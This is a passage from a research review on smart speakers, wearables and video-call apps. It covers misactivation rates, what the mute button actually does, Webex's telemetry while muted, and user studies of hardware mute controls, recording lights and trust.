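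People are also more guarded when a question explicitly mentions listening. Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Users’ Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants*, asked 178 Americans to imagine an assistant with no wake word that would follow conversations and offer help unprompted. Each participant heard about two minutes of a real conversation from linguists' recordings and imagined being one of the speakers. They then suggested services the assistant could offer, such as recommending a restaurant or adding an event to a calendar, and said whether they would let it use the conversation for each.

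Participants refused to share any of the conversation for 47% of the services, agreed to share part of it for 25%, and agreed to share all of it for 28%. They had thought of these services themselves and rated most as useful. About 30% of participants refused every time, 39% always allowed at least some use, and the rest decided case by case. The scenario was hypothetical and the conversations belonged to strangers, so the percentages poorly predict what people would do with a real product.

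People who already owned a speaker had roughly twice the odds of granting more access when other factors were equal. Tabassum and colleagues suggest that experience makes people comfortable, but it is just as possible that people who are already comfortable with microphones are more likely to buy speakers.

Tabassum and colleagues' scenario also has no wake word, and they observe that saying one often implies consent to the request that follows. Without it, an assistant would have to either act without asking or ask permission for almost everything, which would defeat its purpose. A recording indicator would be useless on such a device because it would always be on.

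### Who is missing from the samples

Malkin and colleagues surveyed only owners, which leaves out the people most likely to object. In YouGov's *Technology Usage*, 28% of Americans used a smart speaker and another 18% had stopped using one. Some of those former users may have given up because of the microphone. Malkin and colleagues also left out guests and other bystanders, such as a partner or lodger who lived with the speaker but didn't control it. Echelon Insights' *April 2026 Consumer Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that 45% of Americans had a smart home device in their household, whether it belonged to them or to someone they lived with.

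The extension probably narrowed the sample further. Someone who worries about surveillance will hesitate to install a stranger's software and give it access to an Amazon account. One participant thought installing it took more trust than using the speaker did. People on Mechanical Turk also tend to be younger and better with technology than average. The survey therefore probably understates both concern and ignorance, although nobody can say by how much.

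### What has changed since 2019

The survey figures for speakers are now out of date, partly because the correct answers to the questions have changed. In February 2019, Amazon and Google kept recordings until the owner deleted them. That May, Google announced an option to delete data automatically after 3 or 18 months, and Malkin and colleagues cite press reports that Google Assistant had also stopped saving audio by default. By early 2020, Apple had stopped saving Siri recordings by default, according to the Carnegie Mellon report. Amazon has since added similar options.

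An owner who says today that the company keeps recordings "temporarily" may therefore be right, depending on the product and its settings. Anyone repeating the survey would have to check each participant's account before marking the answer. The new options still fall short of what 49.1% of owners preferred in 2019, a limit shorter than three months. Amazon removed the on-device processing setting in 2025, so what owners had learned about it may now be out of date.

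The gap in survey data is larger for wearables. YouGov found that 34% of Americans used a smartwatch or fitness tracker, a larger share than used a smart speaker. Neither its 2025 surveillance poll nor the LocalCircles survey reports what people think a watch or a pair of glasses picks up when nobody is using it.

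## What devices were measured doing when users thought them idle

Interviews and surveys record what owners believe about an idle speaker. Checking those beliefs requires monitoring the speaker for many hours while people talk near it, which two research teams did around 2020. A third team examined the mute button in video-call apps and also asked users what they thought it did, so belief and behaviour can be compared directly for that control.

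### Playing television to smart speakers

A fair test of misactivation needs a lot of natural speech that can be replayed exactly, so Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) used television shows in *When Speakers Are All Ears*. They played 134 hours of 12 Netflix series, just over a million words, to four Echo Dots from two generations, a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod and a Harman Kardon Invoke, which ran Microsoft's Cortana assistant. Echo owners can choose between four wake words ("Alexa", "Amazon", "Echo" and "Computer"), so they tested each generation with all four. They played everything twice in Boston and twice in London, 536 hours in total, although the Invoke was only on sale in the US.

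The speakers sat in a cabinet insulated against outside noise, with television audio playing at about the volume of casual conversation. A camera recorded whenever a speaker's light came on. The researchers also checked the logs of recordings that Amazon and Google show to account holders, and captured each speaker's network traffic. They counted an activation as a misactivation if the captions from 20 seconds before to 20 seconds after did not contain the wake word.

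Encryption hid the content of the traffic, so the team looked for bursts of data. For each speaker they measured B, the highest upload rate in any one second of an idle week, and A, the lowest peak during at least 135 deliberate requests. They set the threshold for an activation halfway between the two:

X = (A + B) / 2

For the Echo Dot, B was 8.9 kilobytes a second and A was 15.5, which gives a threshold of 12.2 with a clear gap on either side. The method failed for the HomePod because the device sometimes sent 146 kilobytes in a second when idle, while a real request could peak at only 7. The main counts therefore come from the camera.

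### How often it would happen at home

A second-generation Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" had the highest rate, 0.95 misactivations an hour, while the series *Riverdale* was playing. (A web summary by Dubois and colleagues attributes this figure to a Google Home Mini, but in their paper that speaker never exceeds 0.60.) At that rate, a home with the television on for four hours a day would have 3.8 misactivations a day, or almost 1,400 a year.

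Few homes would have that many misactivations. The rate is the highest of 132 combinations of speaker, wake word and series, and it comes from only about ten events in 11 hours of *Riverdale*. Over all 12 series, the same Echo Dot misactivated 53 times in 134 hours, which is 0.40 an hour or 1.6 a day. Even this rate is overstated, because the researchers counted every misactivation in either of two rounds but divided by the hours in one. If none had occurred in both rounds, the average for a single round would be 0.8 a day. The true figure is probably closer to 0.8 than to 1.6, since most misactivations recurred in fewer than a quarter of the replays.

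The speakers had also just been factory reset and heard hundreds of different voices. When the researchers replayed the scenes that had caused misactivations three months later, the Echo Dots reacted to noticeably fewer of them, perhaps because Amazon had adjusted its detection. Nearly all the speakers misactivated less often in London than in Boston.

However, these figures cover only television, not conversation in the house, and the researchers could not rule out that the camera had missed some activations. The 3.8 figure is a high estimate for four hours of television, but a talkative family with a badly chosen wake word could exceed it over a whole day.

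Schönherr and colleagues ran a similar test on 11 speakers from eight manufacturers, with a light sensor taped over each speaker's indicator. They played 24-hour samples of television, news and speech recordings twice each. Whenever a light came on, they replayed the scene ten times and counted the activation only if the speaker reacted again. Two reviewers then confirmed that nobody had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander". The five American series in the test totaled 120 hours, equal to a month of television at four hours a day.

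| Speaker and wake word | Material | Measured by | Misactivations an hour | In four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot (2nd generation), "Echo" | Worst series | Dubois and colleagues | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| Echo Dot (2nd generation), "Echo" | All 12 series | Dubois and colleagues | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| Echo Dot (3rd generation), "Alexa" | Worst series | Dubois and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| Echo Dot (3rd generation), "Alexa" | Five series | Schönherr and colleagues | 0.26 | 1.0 |
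| HomePod, "Hey Siri" | All 12 series | Dubois and colleagues | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| HomePod, "Hey Siri" | Five series | Schönherr and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The HomePod was among the speakers that misactivated most in one laboratory, but it misactivated least of the English-language speakers in the other. Method probably explains much of this difference, because Schönherr and colleagues discarded any misactivation they could not repeat, and the HomePod's confirmed misactivations were less repeatable than those of the Amazon and Google speakers. The software and the programmes also differed. The gap is too large to justify quoting a single rate for "smart speakers", or even for one model.

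Owners' accounts also suggest that 3.8 a day is far too high for most homes. The median owner whom Malkin and colleagues surveyed had roughly 200 accidental recordings on file, and a speaker would reach that number in less than two months at that rate.

### What sets a speaker off, and how much it sends

Many misactivations came from phrases that sound like the wake word. Dubois and colleagues found that "pickle" and "head coach" could activate a speaker listening for "Echo", and that "I'm sorry" could activate one listening for "Hey Siri". Others had no obvious cause, and the researchers could not reproduce them by reading the captions aloud. Unclear speech and foreign languages seemed to increase misactivations. *Narcos*, which has a lot of Spanish dialogue, caused the most per word. Speakers also missed real uses of their wake word. Characters said "computer" 60 times, but only 12 of these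 activated a speaker set to that word.

Schönherr and colleagues tried to predict which phrases would cause trouble. They broke words down into their separate sounds and calculated how far a phrase was from the wake word:

L = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N

S is the number of sounds in the wake word that the phrase replaces, D the number it leaves out, and I the number it adds. N is the total number of sounds, and s, d and i are the weights for each kind of difference. The researchers chose these weights by playing 50,000 dictionary words in synthetic voices and seeing which ones activated the speakers. The best values were 1.46 for a replaced sound, 1.30 for a missing one and 0.24 for an added one, with further adjustments for particular sounds.

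Extra sounds around a wake word therefore do little to prevent a match. "Fresh parmesan" activated a speaker listening for "Amazon" because it contains most of the wake word's sounds. The team recommends two-word wake phrases, since saying "Hey" first takes the user almost no effort and makes an accidental match less likely.

Most misactivations were short. Dubois and colleagues found that half of those on the HomePod, and on the older Echo Dot with two of its wake words, lasted at least four seconds. One in ten on the HomePod lasted at least ten seconds. The characters spoke 131 words a minute on average, so four seconds is about nine words and ten seconds about 22. That is enough to capture someone's name and what is wrong with them, and owners have sued over recordings of this kind. The longest misactivation lasted 43 seconds, but it occurred in only one run and the researchers treated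 it as an outlier.

Schönherr and colleagues also estimated how many misactivations got past the second check on the company's servers. They judged this mainly by how long the light stayed on, treating less than two seconds as a rejection. Depending on the wake word, the servers wrongly accepted about half of the false activations. Microsoft's server did far better, accepting only eight of the Cortana speaker's 197 misactivations, though that speaker misactivated more than any other. It still sent a second or two of sound to the server in each of the other 189 cases.

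The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues opened up also stored 50 acoustic fingerprints, short digital descriptions of particular recordings, so that an "Alexa" in an advert would not start a session. Most were of Amazon's own current adverts. The device reported to Amazon which fingerprints it had matched. These reports contain no speech, but Amazon can learn from them that a particular advert was playing in the room, and the researchers warned that it could use them to profile what a household watches.

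### Newer assistants and watches

No tests on this scale appear to have been published for Alexa+ or for Gemini for Home, Google's newer assistant for speakers. *The reason your Amazon Alexa devices are always listening* (McClure, 2026) still describes an Echo as always listening for its wake word but not always recording, but it is a consumer explainer, not a measurement. The rates above therefore remain the best available, although the tests behind them are six or seven years old.

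*Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), a recent study from Samsung, confirms that the problem persists. It used 3,667 interactions from a commercial voice assistant, of which human reviewers had labelled 1,309 unintentional. The dataset was not a count of everyday use, so it does not show that 36% of all activations are accidental. The researchers' software checks each activation again after the assistant has turned the speech into text, so even when it catches a mistake, the assistant has already transcribed what the person said. The software also learns from signs of a mistake, such as a user saying "stop". At one setting, it caught 41% of the unintentional activations and wrongly blocked 6.5% of real requests made in difficult conditions, such as background noise. Without the learning step, the figures were 25% and 11%.

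A device without a wake word can still capture speech by accident. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. Its microphone opens when the wearer touches an icon or when the assistant starts a conversation, for example with a reminder to drink water. Over six months, the assistant failed to understand 6–7% of requests. After removing duplicates and replies from the middle of conversations, the researchers had 3,030 utterances and judged 71% of them unintended. Many were fragments of background talk, radio or television.

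These were only the failures, so most activations of the watch may well have been deliberate. But a wearer who brushed the icon with a sleeve could have sent part of a conversation for transcription without speaking to the watch. Schneider and colleagues counted utterances, not hours of wear, so their data cannot be used to calculate a rate comparable to those for speakers.

### The mute button in video calls

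People on a video call mute themselves far more readily than speaker owners do, usually with a software mute button in the app. *Are You Really Muted?* (Yang, West and colleagues, 2022) covers what users think this button does and what it actually does. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the idea came from a relative of one of the researchers, who noticed that a microphone light stayed on while he was muted.

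The survey covered 223 people who had worked from home during the pandemic. Nearly all were aged 18 to 44, and most had a degree. The survey's description did not mention privacy. Participants saw a list of situations, such as being in a meeting while muted, and selected those in which they thought their usual app had access to the microphone, then those in which they thought it should.

The 223 people were almost evenly split on whether the app had access while they were muted. 111 (49.8%) thought it did not, and 112 thought it did. Sixty-nine (31%) believed it had access only when they were in a meeting and unmuted, while 49 (22%) believed it had access whenever it was running. People who cared more about privacy were no more likely to choose one answer than another. They agreed much more on what should happen, with 173 (78%) saying the app should have access only when they were in a meeting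 and unmuted.

Yang and colleagues then traced the sound inside ten apps, counting Microsoft's Teams and Skype as one, on Windows, macOS and Linux. An operating system records that an app has opened the microphone but not whether it is reading any sound, so the researchers attached their own software to follow the data from the microphone into each app. They found three kinds of behaviour during mute:

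| What happens during mute | Where the researchers found it | Microphone indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The app keeps reading sound as if unmuted | Webex on Windows and macOS | Stays on |
| The app keeps its access but reads only status signals, such as whether the microphone is silent | Most other installed apps, including Zoom | Stays on |
| The browser cuts off the sound | All the apps that ran in a browser | Goes off |

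The researchers could not tell what Teams and Skype did during mute, because these apps bypass the usual Windows functions. Installed apps kept their permission to use the microphone, but the researchers saw no sign that Zoom and similar apps were reading sound, and the browser versions received none. These findings are narrower than the paper's summary, which states that every app could read the microphone during mute, and narrower still than the university's press release, which states that all of them occasionally gathered raw audio.

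Which half of the participants was right therefore depends on the app and on what they meant by "access". On a laptop, Zoom could still check whether muted users were talking, which is how it can warn people who speak while muted. Users who thought mute cut off Zoom's access to the microphone were wrong, but so were those who thought this access meant Zoom was recording them, as far as the researchers could tell. In a browser, the people who thought mute cut off the microphone were correct. Most participants had described mute as a way to stop other people in the meeting from hearing them, and nothing in the study casts doubt on that.

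Cisco's Webex was the exception. It was reading sound during mute, so the researchers checked whether it sent anything from the computer. Its traffic was encrypted, so they captured the data just before Windows encrypted it. Once a minute, Webex sent Cisco statistics that included the highest, lowest and average gain, which is how much the app amplifies the microphone's signal. A quiet room needs more gain than a loud one, so these numbers vary with the level of sound in the room.

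The package contained no speech. To find out what it could reveal, the researchers played long YouTube videos of six activities (music, cooking or eating, conversation, barking dogs, typing, and cleaning) during muted Webex calls. They trained a neural network on some of the videos and tested it on others. Given seven minutes of readings (only 21 numbers), the network identified the activity 77.8% of the time with the microphone at distances used in training and 89.0% of the time at a greater distance. The paper's overall accuracy, weighted by the amount of test data, was 81.9%, compared with about 17% for guessing.

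This laboratory result came from a single room, with one activity at a time. The network often confused cooking with typing, and it could not pick out sounds much shorter than a minute. Activity in a real kitchen, with a radio on and someone talking, would be harder to classify. The researchers showed only that the data could be used to identify activities; they did not find that Cisco had tried to do so.

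After hearing from the researchers, Cisco changed Webex in its January 2022 release so that the gain figures it sent during mute were set to zero. Kulkarni, the executive in charge of the app, explains in the post *Innovation Behind Webex Mute* that Webex sampled the microphone to warn people who were talking while muted. The analysis ran on the user's computer, and no audio went to Cisco. The gain figures helped to keep volume consistent and to troubleshoot meetings.

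The post does not say that Webex stopped reading the microphone. In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Webex Monitors Microphone Even When Muted, Researchers Say*, Cisco said that some detection continued during mute for features such as the warning and echo cancellation, and that customers could ask the company to disable it. The change therefore ended the transmission that Yang and colleagues had found, but mute still did not work the way 78% of their participants wanted.

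Cisco's privacy promise was that Webex did not "monitor or interfere with your meeting traffic or content". Yang and colleagues thought the statistics contradicted this promise, while Kulkarni repeated it after the change. Sound levels are arguably not content, but few people reading the promise would have guessed that Cisco was receiving a measure of how noisy their room was.

### Evidence of secret recording

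None of these studies found a company secretly recording everything. Dubois and colleagues found no evidence of constant recording and no hidden wake words. On the Amazon and Google speakers, the lights and the companies' logs agreed for at least 96% of misactivations. In one case the log had an entry but the camera recorded no light. In four others the light came on but the log had no entry, and in three of those the traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. The researchers considered such mismatches too rare to indicate stealthy recording. Still, an owner's voice history can occasionally be incomplete.

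The strongest evidence is still the Echo that sent audio only while its light was on, because Schönherr and colleagues decrypted its traffic and did not have to infer the content from the amount of data sent. Dubois and colleagues cite earlier research that looked for phone apps secretly recording and sending audio and found none. They also cite reports that a fault made some Google Home Mini speakers send audio to Google continuously. Users who think a speaker could never do this are therefore mistaken, although a fault is different from a hidden company policy.

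What a traffic study can rule out depends on what it measures. A speaker that streamed compressed speech all day would send about two kilobytes a second. Anyone who added up its idle traffic could notice the total, but someone who checked only for bursts might miss it, because that rate is well below the 12.2 kilobytes a second that Dubois and colleagues used as the Echo Dot's threshold.

A device that turned speech into text before sending it would be even harder to catch. An hour of constant talk at television pace comes to less than 50 kilobytes of text, which could easily go unnoticed among a smart speaker's routine messages. The first-generation Echo was unlikely to do this, because listening for one wake word already took up half of its processor's time. Newer hardware is more capable, and Schönherr and colleagues note that Google had a phone transcribing speech in real time without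 an internet connection in 2019. There is no evidence that any smart speaker does this in secret, but measuring traffic volume cannot rule it out. Traffic volume would not have revealed Webex's statistics either. Yang and colleagues found them by reading the data before it was encrypted, which is much harder to do on a sealed speaker than on a Windows computer.

Traffic also cannot show what a company does with the data it receives. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022) studied this indirectly, by having made-up users with different interests interact with Echo speakers and comparing the adverts they saw with those shown to a control group. The differences indicated that Amazon was inferring people's interests from their interactions, which its policies did not clearly state at the time. Up to 41 advertisers also matched their tracking cookies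 with Amazon's.

Some people who suspect their speaker after seeing an advert may therefore be partly right. Their requests to Alexa may well have influenced the advert, even if the speaker never recorded their other conversations. Amazon does now openly offer to listen to conversations in order to sell things. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon’s new AI devices can listen to conversations and suggest things* that its Bee wearables can turn products people mention into shopping suggestions, for subscribers who opt in.

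### What Amazon has received since 2025

Amazon's removal of the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting in March 2025 changed where some requests go. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* reported that notice of the change apparently went only to owners who had the setting turned on. There cannot have been many of them, because according to BGR the setting existed only on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only for US users whose devices were set to English. Every other Echo was already sending requests to Amazon.

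Even before Amazon removed the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting, speakers with it turned on still sent some audio, despite the name. According to Amazon's description, quoted in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, this included calls, messages and announcements, the samples used to teach Alexa someone's voice, and sounds picked up by the home-security feature Alexa Guard.

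Amazon explained that its new generative AI features depend on the processing power of its cloud. Owners can still choose not to have their recordings saved, but The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) reported that this choice now disables personalisation features.

The change applied only to what an Echo does after activation and left standby as it was. Headlines about "everything you say to" Alexa were accurate if readers understood them to mean requests, but someone who already believed that the speaker recorded every conversation could easily have read them as confirmation.

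The change also had a less obvious effect on misactivations. When one of the three affected models woke by mistake with the setting on, it presumably processed the audio on the device, as it did with real requests. Since 28 March 2025, audio from both has gone to Amazon.

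## Tests of mute switches, lights and other signals

Schönherr and colleagues had to take control of an Echo and decrypt its traffic to find out what it sent. Owners can't do that, so they have to judge from the outside whether the microphone is on. Several research groups have built controls meant to make this easier and tested them on people.

A mute switch, light or other signal can affect both trust, meaning how confident people are that the sensor is off when they want it off, and accuracy, meaning whether their belief matches what the sensor is doing. Most of these studies measure only trust. If Amazon describes the Echo's microphone button correctly, people who doubt it are mistaken, and trusting it more would make them more accurate. More trust would make people less accurate if a button did nothing.

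### A microphone that runs on room light

For *Powering for Privacy*, Do, Arora and colleagues (2023) first interviewed ten people who avoided smart speakers mainly because of privacy. The participants wanted to see for themselves that a microphone was off. The researchers showed them mock-ups of three battery-free microphones, powered by the warmth of a fingertip, by rubbing, or by light let in by opening a cover. One participant said a coffee cup might set off the touch version, and others thought rubbing would be too much effort. The researchers built the version with a cover and called it Candid Mic.

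Candid Mic is a small hinged case. Its base holds photodiodes, which turn light into electricity, and its lid holds the microphone and a radio circuit. The wires between them cross the hinge, where the user can see them. Opening the case exposes the photodiodes to light and connects the wires. Closing it cuts power to the microphone in two independent ways, by blocking the light and by separating the wires.

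Each photodiode supplies about 250 billionths of a watt in ordinary room light, which is too little for Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Candid Mic therefore reflects a radio signal from a separate transmitter. Sound changes the microphone's capacitance (its ability to store electric charge), which shifts the frequency of a small circuit and alters the reflected signal. A receiver turns these changes back into sound. Two more photodiodes power the indicator, a film over green paper. The film is magenta without power and turns clear at 0.45 volts, showing the green.

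Do and colleagues tested the design in a within-subjects experiment with 16 people who had privacy concerns about smart speakers. Each person used both Candid Mic and an Echo Dot with its ordinary mute button, and the researchers varied which came first. Participants watched a video about each device, asked it about the weather, tried muting it, and then rated their confidence that the muted microphone had "no ability to hear what I am saying". The median rating was 5 for Candid Mic and 2.5 for the Echo Dot. Fourteen people rated Candid Mic higher, one rated the two equally and one rated the Echo Dot higher. Participants were slightly less confident that Candid Mic would hear them when unmuted, with a median of 4.5 compared with 5 for the Echo Dot.

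The difference in trust is large, but the comparison was uneven. Participants could see how Candid Mic cut its power, while nobody told them that the Echo Dot also has a hardware cut-off. Do and colleagues accept that this may have lowered the Echo's ratings. They would have needed another group that was told about the Echo's circuit to find out how much seeing the disconnection adds to hearing about it.

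The Candid Mic that participants used was also simulated, because the working prototype was too sensitive to its position and the lighting. When someone opened the case and spoke, a hidden microphone recorded them, and a researcher behind a one-way mirror fed the recording to the Alexa app. When they closed the case, the researcher stopped. A concealed battery powered the indicator. The researchers explained this afterwards. It is normal to fake a function this way to test a design before the engineering is ready.

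Participants placed a lot of trust in a disconnection that had no effect on the microphone recording them. One suspected, correctly for this test, that the indicator might be on a circuit unrelated to the microphone, in which case "it could be false".

### Conditions for a believable control

In their 2026 paper *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*, Do and colleagues draw three principles from this work. People should control a sensor through a physical action they already understand, such as covering it. The sensor's state should be easy to notice, and a physical link should guarantee that the state people see is the real one. The sensor should come on only through a deliberate action and switch off by itself when the person has finished. Candid Mic only partly meets the last principle, because it stays on until someone closes the case.

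A webcam cover comes closer to meeting all three. *Smart Webcam Cover* (Do, Park and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 200 users and found that 61.5% occasionally forgot to put their cover back after using the camera. It proposes a film over the lens that is opaque unless a current runs through it. The user presses a button to make the film clear, and it turns opaque again when a separate sensor detects that the webcam's own light has gone out. Malware that switched on the camera without its light would therefore record only the opaque film. In an experiment with 20 people who already covered their webcams, participants trusted the film more than a manual cover, although the test was remote and used a video prototype.

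The third example is a radio tag like those in door fobs and payment cards. Its antenna has a gap, and pressing the tag pushes red conductive liquid into the gap so that a reader can detect the tag. When the user lets go, the liquid runs back. Seventeen people trusted this tag more than an ordinary one, even when the ordinary tag was in a wallet designed to block radio signals.

All three experiments measured what people believed. The 2026 paper defines trust as users' confidence that privacy controls work as they expect, which users can have whether or not the controls work. Whether they are right depends on the physical guarantee, which they cannot fully check by looking. Do and colleagues describe a dishonest Candid Mic with a capacitor that stores enough charge to keep the microphone running after the case closes, even though the user would still see the wires separate. They call such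 a display "privacy theater" and have no complete solution to it.

A control can also protect people without gaining their trust. A research microphone called PrivacyMic uses electronic filters to remove audible sound, including speech, before any processor receives it. The 2026 paper argues that these filters are unlikely to reassure people who don't know how circuits work.

The three principles also apply only to some threats. They cover data collection by devices that people own, so they cannot help with a recording that a company already has. For the webcam and the speaker, they assume a remote attacker who cannot tamper with the hardware. They largely leave out bystanders, because a control that follows the owner's wishes may not protect a guest. Another suggestion is to have one company make the microphone and another run the assistant, to separate the business interests involved. Some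 people in the Candid Mic experiment said they would distrust any microphone from a company they distrusted, however carefully they inspected it.

### Add-on devices in 24 homes

The households that Chandrasekaran and colleagues visited had the same concern about who makes a control. In interviews of about 90 minutes, 30 people tried three ways of silencing a speaker, in random order: its own mute button, a remote-controlled socket that cut its power (first named Blackout, later PowerCut), and a device called Obfuscator.

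Obfuscator sits beside the speaker and emits strong ultrasound at 27 kilohertz. People can't hear it, but the speaker's microphone distorts it into noise that drowns out speech. Early versions enclosed the speaker in a cylinder with a door. Two pilot users disliked opening and closing the door by hand, and thought that shutting it would mark them out as worried about privacy. The cylinder also hid the speaker's light. The final version was a remote-controlled glass candle holder filled with decorative sand.

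Everyone found the mute button less convenient than the two remote-controlled add-ons, Obfuscator and the socket, because they had to walk over to it, though people complained of having too many remotes already. They liked that with Obfuscator, unlike the socket, the speaker was ready as soon as the jamming stopped. But Obfuscator took up space, needed another cable, and made some owners worry about their pets. With either add-on, they also had to check its state before speaking to Alexa, which spoiled the spontaneity they had bought the speaker for. Participants thought of the devices as insurance in case of proven wrongdoing, and one compared them to locking the doors at night.

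Participants trusted both add-ons more than the built-in button. The speaker's manufacturer had not made them, and neither was connected to the internet. Participants said they would have little trust in an add-on from the speaker's manufacturer or from a company with a similar business model. Some nevertheless thought the ideal control would be built in and voice-activated. This control would need a live microphone to hear the command to unmute.

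Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not aim to measure how well the devices protected privacy. Cutting the power is certain to work, but jamming is less reliable. *Powering for Privacy* cites research in which a jammed microphone could still capture conversation, depending on the type of microphone and the direction of the jamming. Amazon describes the Echo's button as a hardware cut-off, so an owner who trusts Obfuscator more than the button may be placing more trust in the weaker protection.

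The socket's light also confused participants. It glowed red when the speaker had power, and participants took the colour to mean something was broken. On an Echo, red means the microphones are off, so a home with both devices would have red lights with nearly opposite meanings.

*Making Privacy Graspable* describes the Privacy Hat, an object that the user places on top of an Echo Dot to mute it. Everyone in the room can see the hat. A distance sensor beside the speaker detects it, and a small computer wired to the mute button triggers the button. The designers knew that a remote control would be easier, but they hoped that walking over and placing the hat would make people think about when they wanted the speaker to listen.

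In a focus group about a prototype hat for muting Echo speakers, the four Echo owners wanted the hat to cover the speaker completely because this would feel more secure. Full coverage would not change how the prototype works, since a button mutes the speaker and almost any object would trigger it. The designers planned a four-week field study, with two weeks of ordinary muting followed by two weeks with the hat. Their poster covers only the prototype and the focus group, so it provides no evidence on whether the hat leads people to mute more often.

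### Using voice and gaze to decide when to listen

A mute button also fails when people forget to press it. Mhaidli, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this in *Listen Only When Spoken To* by using two things people already do when they address someone: speaking up and looking at them.

The researchers built their own speaker, which ran Alexa. In the voice-level version, a second microphone measured only loudness, and the main microphone came on when someone spoke above a set level. In the gaze version, a depth camera tracked which way a person's head was facing, and the main microphone came on when they faced the speaker. In both versions, users still had to say "Alexa". A ring of lights was red when the main microphone was off, green when it was listening for the wake word, and blue after activation.

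In the first experiment, ten students tried to activate the speaker from up to 4.5 metres away. They did not need significantly more attempts with either version than with the same speaker without the new controls, though with so few people the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference. An Echo Dot responded more reliably than any version of their prototype.

In the second experiment, nine pairs of people planned a meal, a trip or an evening at the cinema. They had to ask the speaker for information but keep parts of the discussion private from it. Each pair used the voice-level version, the gaze version and an ordinary mute button.

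| Result | Mute button | Voice level | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ranked it first for privacy (of 18) | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| People who ranked it first for usability (of 18) | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Average usability score (out of 100) | 71.6 | 70.5 | 50.8 |
| Median share of private discussions with the microphone off | 80% | 80% | 90% |

Most people thought the mute button gave them the most privacy, but in four of the nine sessions nobody pressed it during any of the private discussions. Nobody ranked the gaze version first for privacy, but it kept the microphone off most often. It did so significantly more often than the button, while the difference between the button and voice level could have been chance.

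The participants had some reason for their ranking, since a mute button does silence the microphone when someone presses it, and they liked the red light that confirmed this. But they seem to have judged the button by what it does and overlooked how often they would forget to press it. The researchers had told them which parts to keep private, so people at home, who get no such instructions, might forget even more often.

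Participants also had good reason to dislike the gaze version, which keeps a camera running to turn a microphone off. One person said, "Now someone is always listening and seeing me." This person was wrong about the listening, since the main microphone was off most of the time, but described the camera reasonably. Mhaidli and colleagues accept that their controls require as much trust as an ordinary speaker, because users have to believe that the extra sensor does only what the designers say.

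Another flaw in the gaze version was that looking at the speaker to check its light turned on the microphone, so users could not see for themselves that it was off when they looked away.

### Taking the device off

A wearable device offers a simpler signal, because the wearer can remove it. In *The Pen*, Tussa and Heredia (2026) built an assistant that looks like a pen, sits behind the ear, and has a microphone, a camera and a speaker. The wearer puts it on for a task and takes it off afterwards. The wearer presses it to take a photo, or presses and holds it to ask a question aloud, and it vibrates to give feedback. Six people tried it while reading and while working at a whiteboard, in sessions of 12 to 30 minutes.

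The researchers told participants that putting the device on would start a session, but participants did not always experience it that way. One felt that the session began only with a press. A product that treated wearing the device as consent to recording could therefore start recording before some wearers thought the session had begun.

Participants agreed that taking the device off ended the session, and they felt free of any sense that it was still involved. This too is evidence about trust, because the study did not check what the electronics did once the device was in someone's pocket. The parts that Tussa and Heredia list do not include a sensor that detects removal. For the signal to be accurate as well as convincing, removal would have to cut the power to the microphone and camera.

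### Whether anyone notices the light

A light can correct someone's belief only if they see it and know what it means. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested this with 98 people at laptops that had a blue light beside the webcam. Participants thought the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. They read, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a video, and then took a short paper test in front of the laptop. The webcam switched on for ten seconds during each part.

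Afterwards, the researchers first asked whether anything unexpected had happened. About 28% of participants mentioned the light or the webcam coming on during the computer task, and nobody mentioned it for the paper test. When participants then chose from a list of events, 45% selected the light for the computer task and 5% for the paper test. A list can encourage guessing, but the recordings gave similar results. Among participants with usable footage, 49% looked at the camera during the computer task and 4% during the paper test.

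The 5% figure is probably more relevant to smart speakers, since people rarely sit facing them. A speaker's light can also be on for much less than ten seconds, because many misactivations end within a second or two. But a speaker's ring of light may be easier to see than a webcam's small dot, so the percentage may not hold for speakers.

Of the 44 people who selected the light for the computer task, 20 did not also select "The webcam began recording". Some may not have realised that they could choose more than one answer, but others had probably seen a light without knowing what it meant.

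Portnoff and colleagues then tried a more obvious signal on another 81 people. For 44 of them, a large red camera symbol flashed across the screen and then shrank into a corner, where it kept blinking. During the computer task, 93% noticed it, compared with 41% of those who had only the light. During the paper test, the figures were 59% and 5%.

The symbol made far more people notice something, but it did not make more of them realise that the camera was on. In the computer task, 25% of the people shown the symbol said that the webcam had started recording, compared with 38% of those who had only the light, though that difference could be chance. Some people shown the symbol remembered only red arrows or shapes.

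The symbol would also flash across the screen at the start of every video call, and an attacker with control of the computer could disable it because it is software. Attackers can sometimes disable lights too. Portnoff and colleagues cite an attack on older Mac laptops that recorded video with the light off. Even someone who watched the light carefully and understood it would have wrongly believed that the camera was not recording.

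Bystanders have more trouble with such signals than the person at the laptop, because the camera is on someone else's moving body. Koelle, Wolf and Boll (2018), in *Beyond LED Status Lights*, examined how body-worn cameras should notify the people around them. According to *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025), they found that ordinary status lights are often too subtle to show that a camera is recording. Koelle, Wallbaum and colleagues (2019) tested a screen-based indicator in everyday settings. They point out that the shape of these cameras makes it hard for bystanders to tell whether they are "in the frame", which a simple recording light cannot show either.

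Newer research on smart glasses has mostly asked for people's opinions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked survey respondents whether the recording lights on current glasses are adequate. It listed two possible shortcomings: bystanders could easily overlook the light, and the camera's range and resolution were unclear. Such answers can show dissatisfaction but not how many people walk past a recording camera without noticing.

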